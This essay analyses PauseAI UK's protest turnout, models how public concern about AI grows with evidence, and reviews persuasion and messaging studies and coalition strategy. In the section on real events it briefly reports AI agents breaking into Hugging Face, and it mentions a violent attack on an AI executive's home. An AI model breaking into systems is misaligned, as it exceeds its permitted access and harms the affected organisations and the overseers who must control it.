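|---|---|---|
| 300 | no growth | 9 months |
| 400 | 21 months | 6 months |
| 700 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 5 months | 3 months |

The right-hand column is probably the fairer comparison, because both newspapers name PauseAI UK as the only organiser in November. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* announces a separate march on 5 December, starting from the same BBC building. It lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright and environmental damage among its reasons, but does not mention extinction. If PauseAI brought 400 people without its partner, it did better than in February, though a chart of total attendance would show slow growth.

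The split also illustrates a disagreement about coalitions. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement had benefited from many different groups pursuing one broad goal. The researcher Anton Leicht argued that a mass movement on AI would probably end up promoting misguided proposals. People who join a coalition march over data centres count towards its attendance, whatever they think of superhuman AI.

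San Francisco has had its own series of marches, called Stop the AI Race. Their organiser, the activist and former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, counted nearly 200 people in March 2026. The march Sloan joined followed on 11 July. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reported about 400 people, Rote Fahne News' *San Francisco* around 350, and Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* over 200, citing the San Francisco Chronicle. Depending on the estimate, attendance either roughly doubled or hardly grew in under four months. At least six groups supported the July march, including PauseAI and QuitGPT, and many of the marchers were worried about jobs as local technology companies laid off staff.

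Membership figures are also hard to compare. PauseAI reports, in undated figures, more than 2,000 members of its online chat server and over 100 volunteers worldwide, while Miller's figure of about 120 volunteers covers Britain alone. The tens of thousands who signed up in September may only have filled in a form. If 20,000 of them were in Britain and 600 people marched there in November, at most 3% of the new British supporters took part.

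### Concern or better organising?

Between 2023 and 2026, AI improved, warnings about it multiplied, and PauseAI UK gained staff, experience and allies. Because these changes happened together, half a dozen protests are too few to separate their effects. The organisers also chose the dates. PauseAI called a protest at Bletchley Park in November 2023 because the first international AI Safety Summit was meeting there, and its May 2024 protests in 14 cities came shortly before the next summit, in Seoul. The February march came straight after a training conference for organisers in Brussels. This timing affects turnout independently of how many people are worried.

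Twice, though, either AI progress or organising effort changed without the other. In February 2025, Miller was busy with other things and put far less work into the protest, and attendance dropped although AI was still improving. He said turnout is always strongly correlated with the work that goes into organising. This is one event, recalled by its organiser, but his account goes against his interest in attributing growth to AI.

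September 2026 was the reverse. The news changed within days and sign-ups rose enormously, too quickly for the group to have multiplied its staff or skills. Like the accident at Three Mile Island, this is good evidence that a shock can bring people to a movement. The November march was larger than PauseAI's share of the one in February, perhaps several times larger, but far fewer than tens of thousands came. Newly worried people found the website by themselves, but getting them to Downing Street took two months of planning and mostly failed.

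Repeating Klandermans and Oegema's Dutch study in Britain would be impractical. The march drew 300 people from a country of nearly 70 million, so researchers would have to interview about 230,000 people to find one who went. PauseAI UK could instead ask the supporters on its own list when they first worried about AI, who told them about the march and why they did or didn't come. It could also telephone a random half of them before the next protest. If it had 20,000 supporters, and 2% of those it called came compared with 1% of the rest, 200 people would come from the first half and 100 from the second. Chance would almost never produce so large a gap, and the two halves would be equally concerned on average, so the extra 100 people would have come because of the calls.

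## Should campaigners persuade people or let AI progress do it?

PauseAI UK spends little effort on making the public worry about AI. Miller's reasons are that other organisations already put substantial resources into mass communication and that he expects AI progress to do most of the persuading. He wants his group to be the one that worried people find. He therefore values its well-known name and its prominence in search results, because they let the group grow automatically whenever concern grows, including when AI companies' own progress causes that concern.

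This is sensible for a group that spends about £100,000 a year. That is roughly a seventh of a penny per Briton, too little to send everyone a leaflet. The money goes further when spent organising people who are already worried. Miller has found that people sign up for a conference or a talk more readily than for a protest, so he plans to hold such events close to protests and invite the same people to both. The group has also built an online platform that gives volunteers a list of tasks. Such work can make a march larger even if concern doesn't rise.

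The plan still relies on somebody else to persuade the public if AI progress doesn't. Miller claims only that persuasion isn't his group's comparative advantage "at the moment", not that it is useless.

### What persuasion would buy

In the evidence-threshold model, persuasion lowers people's thresholds and AI progress raises the evidence. Both narrow the gap between the two, so the effect of persuasion can be measured in months of AI progress. Suppose a campaign lowers everybody's threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation when the evidence line is at z = −3. The concerned share grows about 2.2 times, from 0.135% to 0.298%. If evidence rises by 0.28 standard deviations a year, as in the earlier examples, AI progress would take about 11 months to have the same effect.

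The table shows the effect of the same campaign at other times. The last column is the number of unconcerned people whose thresholds the campaign has to lower for each one who becomes concerned.

| Position of the line (z) | Concerned per million before | Concerned per million after | Increase | People shifted per newly concerned person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 32 | 88 | 2.8 times | 17,600 |
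| −3 | 1,350 | 2,980 | 2.2 times | 610 |
| −2 | 22,750 | 40,060 | 1.8 times | 56 |
| −1 | 158,700 | 226,600 | 1.4 times | 12 |

Early outreach can help as much as later outreach, though it looks discouraging because almost nobody visibly changes their mind. At z = −3, campaigners have to shift about 610 people for one to become concerned. The other 609 also move closer to their thresholds, and any whom the line eventually reaches will become concerned 11 months sooner. If the shift lasts, an early campaign therefore brings concern forward by as many months as a late one. If it fades, most of the effect will be gone before the line arrives, and campaigners would do better to wait until one person in 12 responds.

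### Three minutes of reading and an hour of talk

In *Effective AI Outreach*, Noah Wilson argues that most sceptics have never understood the case for AI risk, rather than having rejected it. He cites a 2023 survey in which 67% of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, but 72% worried little or not at all about it. He wanted to know whether a short explanation could change this.

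Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts. One reported that experts were worried, and another explained how an AI could take its goals too literally and seek power to achieve them. The third compared humans dealing with superhuman AI to an eight-year-old who has to hire adults to run a company. The last was a story in which people gradually lose control. Reading the text and answering the questions took three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were much more concerned, and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson recruited 80 of the participants through a paid survey site for $125.71, or about $1.57 each. If the effect were real and lasting, outreach would be very cheap.

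The study can't show that it was either. The other 20 participants were Wilson's friends and family. He asked people only after they had read the text whether it had changed their concern, and gave them three answers for an increase but only one for a decrease. He had no comparison group that read something unrelated, and he didn't ask anyone again later. The story scored highest, but the differences between the texts could easily be due to chance.

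*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. He then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies carried on largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

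The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Ten experts are too few to show much, but the pattern would make sense if people who know an argument have already taken it into account. Campaigners may therefore gain less each time they repeat an argument.

The newcomers' result shows roughly how much persuasion a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes. Every group began with similar estimates, so the newcomers went from about 50% to 62%, a gain of 0.7 bits of evidence. If thresholds have a standard deviation of three bits, as in the earlier illustration, that gain is about a quarter of it. The campaign in the table would therefore have to move the whole country as far as an hour with a leading advocate moved a few interested newcomers. If it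 reached only a tenth of the population, its effect at z = −3 would equal about six weeks of AI progress.

Even this is probably generous. The audience chose to attend, there was no comparison group, and people gave their second answers as soon as the event ended. Some may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two people reporting the results.

There is better evidence from experiments. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that accounts of existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about AI's current harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial from March 2026, in which Social Change Lab compared 3,467 British adults' willingness to act on different AI harms. That is closer to what organisers need than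 a measure of concern, but willingness doesn't always lead to action. Most of the Dutch residents who wanted to attend the 1983 demonstration stayed at home.

Persuasion can also fade quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found in experiments that human persuaders changed attitudes by 7.3 percentage points immediately after a conversation, but by only 0.4 points at a later follow-up. AI persuaders' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in concern about AI faded by the same proportion as the human persuaders' effect, the remaining shift would equal the effect of two or three weeks of AI progress.

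People may stay concerned for longer if they hear the arguments repeatedly from friends. Somebody who joins a local group after a talk will hear them at every meeting. Organising could therefore be the best way to make persuasion last, in which case Miller's local groups may do more for public opinion than he expects.

### Which dangers should campaigners talk about?

Outreach could also fail by using the wrong message. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talk of extinction mobilises people poorly because they defend themselves against reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage little with dangers unconnected to their own lives. According to the paper, web searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction and rose only in August 2025, when newspapers covered suicides linked to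 chatbots.

They tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans that October, three on each of six subjects. Each question showed four messages, and respondents chose the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, followed by children. Extinction ranked last overall and last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

A ranking can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. Extinction could come last whether all 18 messages made people more willing to act or none did. Jobs ranked first, but a message about jobs might be popular without bringing anyone to a march. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

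Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people already in AI safety are unusually able to respond to reminders of death by taking action. If so, the people with the lowest thresholds differ from everyone else in more than their thresholds, and the arguments that recruited the first members may not work on the next ones, even when the evidence is stronger.

Real events may overcome some of this resistance. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with American conservatives and liberals. In late July, the researchers started with current problems, such as jobs and harm to children, then argued that catastrophe was possible because the heads of AI companies had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with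 the story of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Many participants were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

The second script also differed in other ways. For example, it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced a weak claim that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising. Focus groups are also too small to measure how much opinion changed. But most participants had not heard of the break-in before, although it had been public for weeks, so somebody still had to tell them about the evidence that AI progress had produced.

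This blurs Miller's distinction between persuading people and letting AI progress persuade them. In the model's terms, the researchers moved the line for their participants by reporting something that had already happened, without needing to lower any thresholds. Campaigners could do the same on a larger scale, which may be easier than winning an argument about machines that don't exist yet.

### A broader movement or a clearer demand?

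If people care more about jobs and children than extinction, campaigners could build a movement around those concerns. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for this. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction but thinks campaigners have to take "side roads" to reach that issue. He imagines a family in Ohio whose father is uneasy about AI at work. A company is building a data centre behind the local school, the teenager spends hours with ChatGPT, and the eldest child wants to leave college for a construction job. Sherman wants the movement to take up all these worries.

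Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that people already harmed by AI will fight hardest. AI companies have more money than any campaign, so he thinks safety advocates need allies with power of their own. In his view, a few executives and investors can make dangerous decisions without answering to anyone. He regards lost jobs and surveillance as symptoms of that problem, which extinction campaigners also want to solve.

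Transformer also warns against frightening people without organising them. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man after somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had reportedly written about extinction by AI and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. A broad movement might have given his fear a peaceful outlet, but nobody can know this from one case.

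Anton Leicht objects that a movement that takes up everybody's grievances becomes an "omnicause" and drops extinction. Limits on data centres may attract many supporters without making AI safer. He thinks the safety field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy mass movement could damage both. McCoy replies that Congress will pass AI laws anyway, and that they will reflect whichever groups get involved. Extinction also already ranked last among the public's AI worries in a 2025 poll, so campaigning on other worries alongside it may do it little harm.

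A broad movement could also lose control of its demand. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one participant relays the argument that skilled politicians tend to take over any large body of political support that amateurs have assembled. The example is the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created to protect the public from railway companies but which the railways arguably used to suppress competition. AI companies could similarly set up a safety body that approves their own research and forbids everyone else's. PauseAI answers that a clear demand, trained local leaders and a shared culture would make its supporters harder to divert.

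Miller takes a middle position. He calls worries about jobs or autonomous weapons a stepping stone towards confronting extinction. But he refuses to soften the demand for a pause, and he thinks having it in the group's name protects against drift.

The Engagious focus groups are some evidence against relying on the stepping stone alone. The first round began with jobs and children but still failed to convince conservatives that catastrophe was plausible. Participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", but not a pause. A coalition built on everyday worries might therefore win useful rules without bringing PauseAI closer to its main aim.

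### Preparing for the next scare

Another strategy is to prepare for a sudden change in opinion. Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who previously studied cognitive biases, thinks current polls are a poor guide to how people will react to more dangerous AI. In *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, he argues that people can be impressed by a chatbot without fearing it, because it lacks lasting goals and can do little by itself. He argues that an AI with goals, persistence and the ability to act would seem more like a person, and people already know that other people can be dangerous.

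Herd's precedent is COVID-19, when attitudes changed within weeks as a few people became alarmed and forcefully told others to be alarmed too. If he is right that gains in intelligence alone don't frighten people much, the flat polls since 2023 aren't evidence against a later surge. This also makes his forecast hard to test until such AI appears.

He hoped for clumsy AI agents that would do visible damage before any were capable of taking over. Events in the summer of 2026 came fairly close to this. Sign-ups to PauseAI surged, but answers to the few poll questions that allow a comparison changed little. Frightening behaviour by AI agents evidently doesn't shift public opinion by itself.

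Campaigners can prepare by deciding what they will say. In *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, Herd advises them to listen, avoid exaggerating their certainty and never imply that their audience is stupid. He tried this on a close friend who worked in machine learning. Their first serious conversation about the danger went badly. In a calmer one, they found that they mainly disagreed about timing, since the friend thought AI of this kind was 30 years away, if it ever came. A frightening demonstration might persuade someone like this more easily than another argument that such AI would be dangerous.

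Miller's plans for a disaster are more practical. PauseAI UK's volunteers would contact every major British newspaper to get a global pause mentioned in its reports. They would also protest outside Downing Street every day until the prime minister opened negotiations. For both plans, the group must recruit and train people before the disaster.

Some researchers use the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which concern is high enough to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. The worried people could be voters, ministers or the heads of AI companies, and the cause could be an accident or a persuasive book. This idea usefully corrects the evidence-threshold model, which counts everyone equally, because a few hundred worried officials could matter more than a million worried voters if the officials are the ones who have to act.

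Such a moment may never come, or may come too late. If people are convinced only by AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, there may be little time before a worse catastrophe. Governments might also fail to agree, or decide that AI's benefits justify the risk. Herd hopes that public alarm would lead governments to take control of the most advanced projects. But he fears that a slowdown in the United States alone would make its race with China closer and tempt developers to neglect safety.

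### What if the danger comes first?

Waiting for AI progress can fail even if the evidence-threshold model is correct. The model predicts how concern grows with evidence, but not how much evidence people will have seen when AI becomes able to cause an irreversible catastrophe. If the line is at z = −1 when that happens, only 16% of people will be concerned. If governments won't act until half the population is worried, they will act too late.

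The table shows how many people are concerned when the danger arrives, depending on where the line is and how far campaigners have permanently lowered everybody's threshold.

| Line when AI becomes dangerous (z) | No campaign | Thresholds lowered by 0.25σ | Thresholds lowered by 1σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 4% | 16% |
| −1 | 16% | 23% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 84% |

Faster AI progress doesn't help if the danger and the visible evidence advance together. The line reaches z = −1 sooner, but the danger arrives sooner too, and the same 16% of people are concerned when it does. Campaigners just have less time to persuade people. They would have about seven years if the line moved from z = −3 to z = −1 at 0.28 standard deviations a year, and three and a half if it moved twice as fast.

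Which row applies depends partly on what counts as concern. The line is close to the middle if concern means being at least somewhat worried about extinction, as 45% of Americans are, but at about −1.6 if it means ranking AI among one's top two issues, as 6% do. Politicians probably respond more to the 6%, so the timing problem may be serious even though mild worry is common.

To raise the concerned share from 16% to half, campaigners would have to lower thresholds across the whole country by one standard deviation, four times as much as the Harvard event may have lowered them for its newcomers, and the effect would have to last. No experiment has produced anything close to this. Making evidence visible earlier may be more achievable. If companies had to report dangerous incidents promptly and campaigners publicised the reports, the line would move forward without AI becoming any more dangerous.

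Alternatively, campaigners could try to succeed with fewer people. In Britain, 16% of the population is about 11 million. If one in 18 of them marched, as one in 18 Dutch sympathisers did in 1983, the crowd would be about 600,000, even with most of the country still unconcerned. PauseAI UK's strategy makes most sense as a bet that a crowd of that size would be enough.
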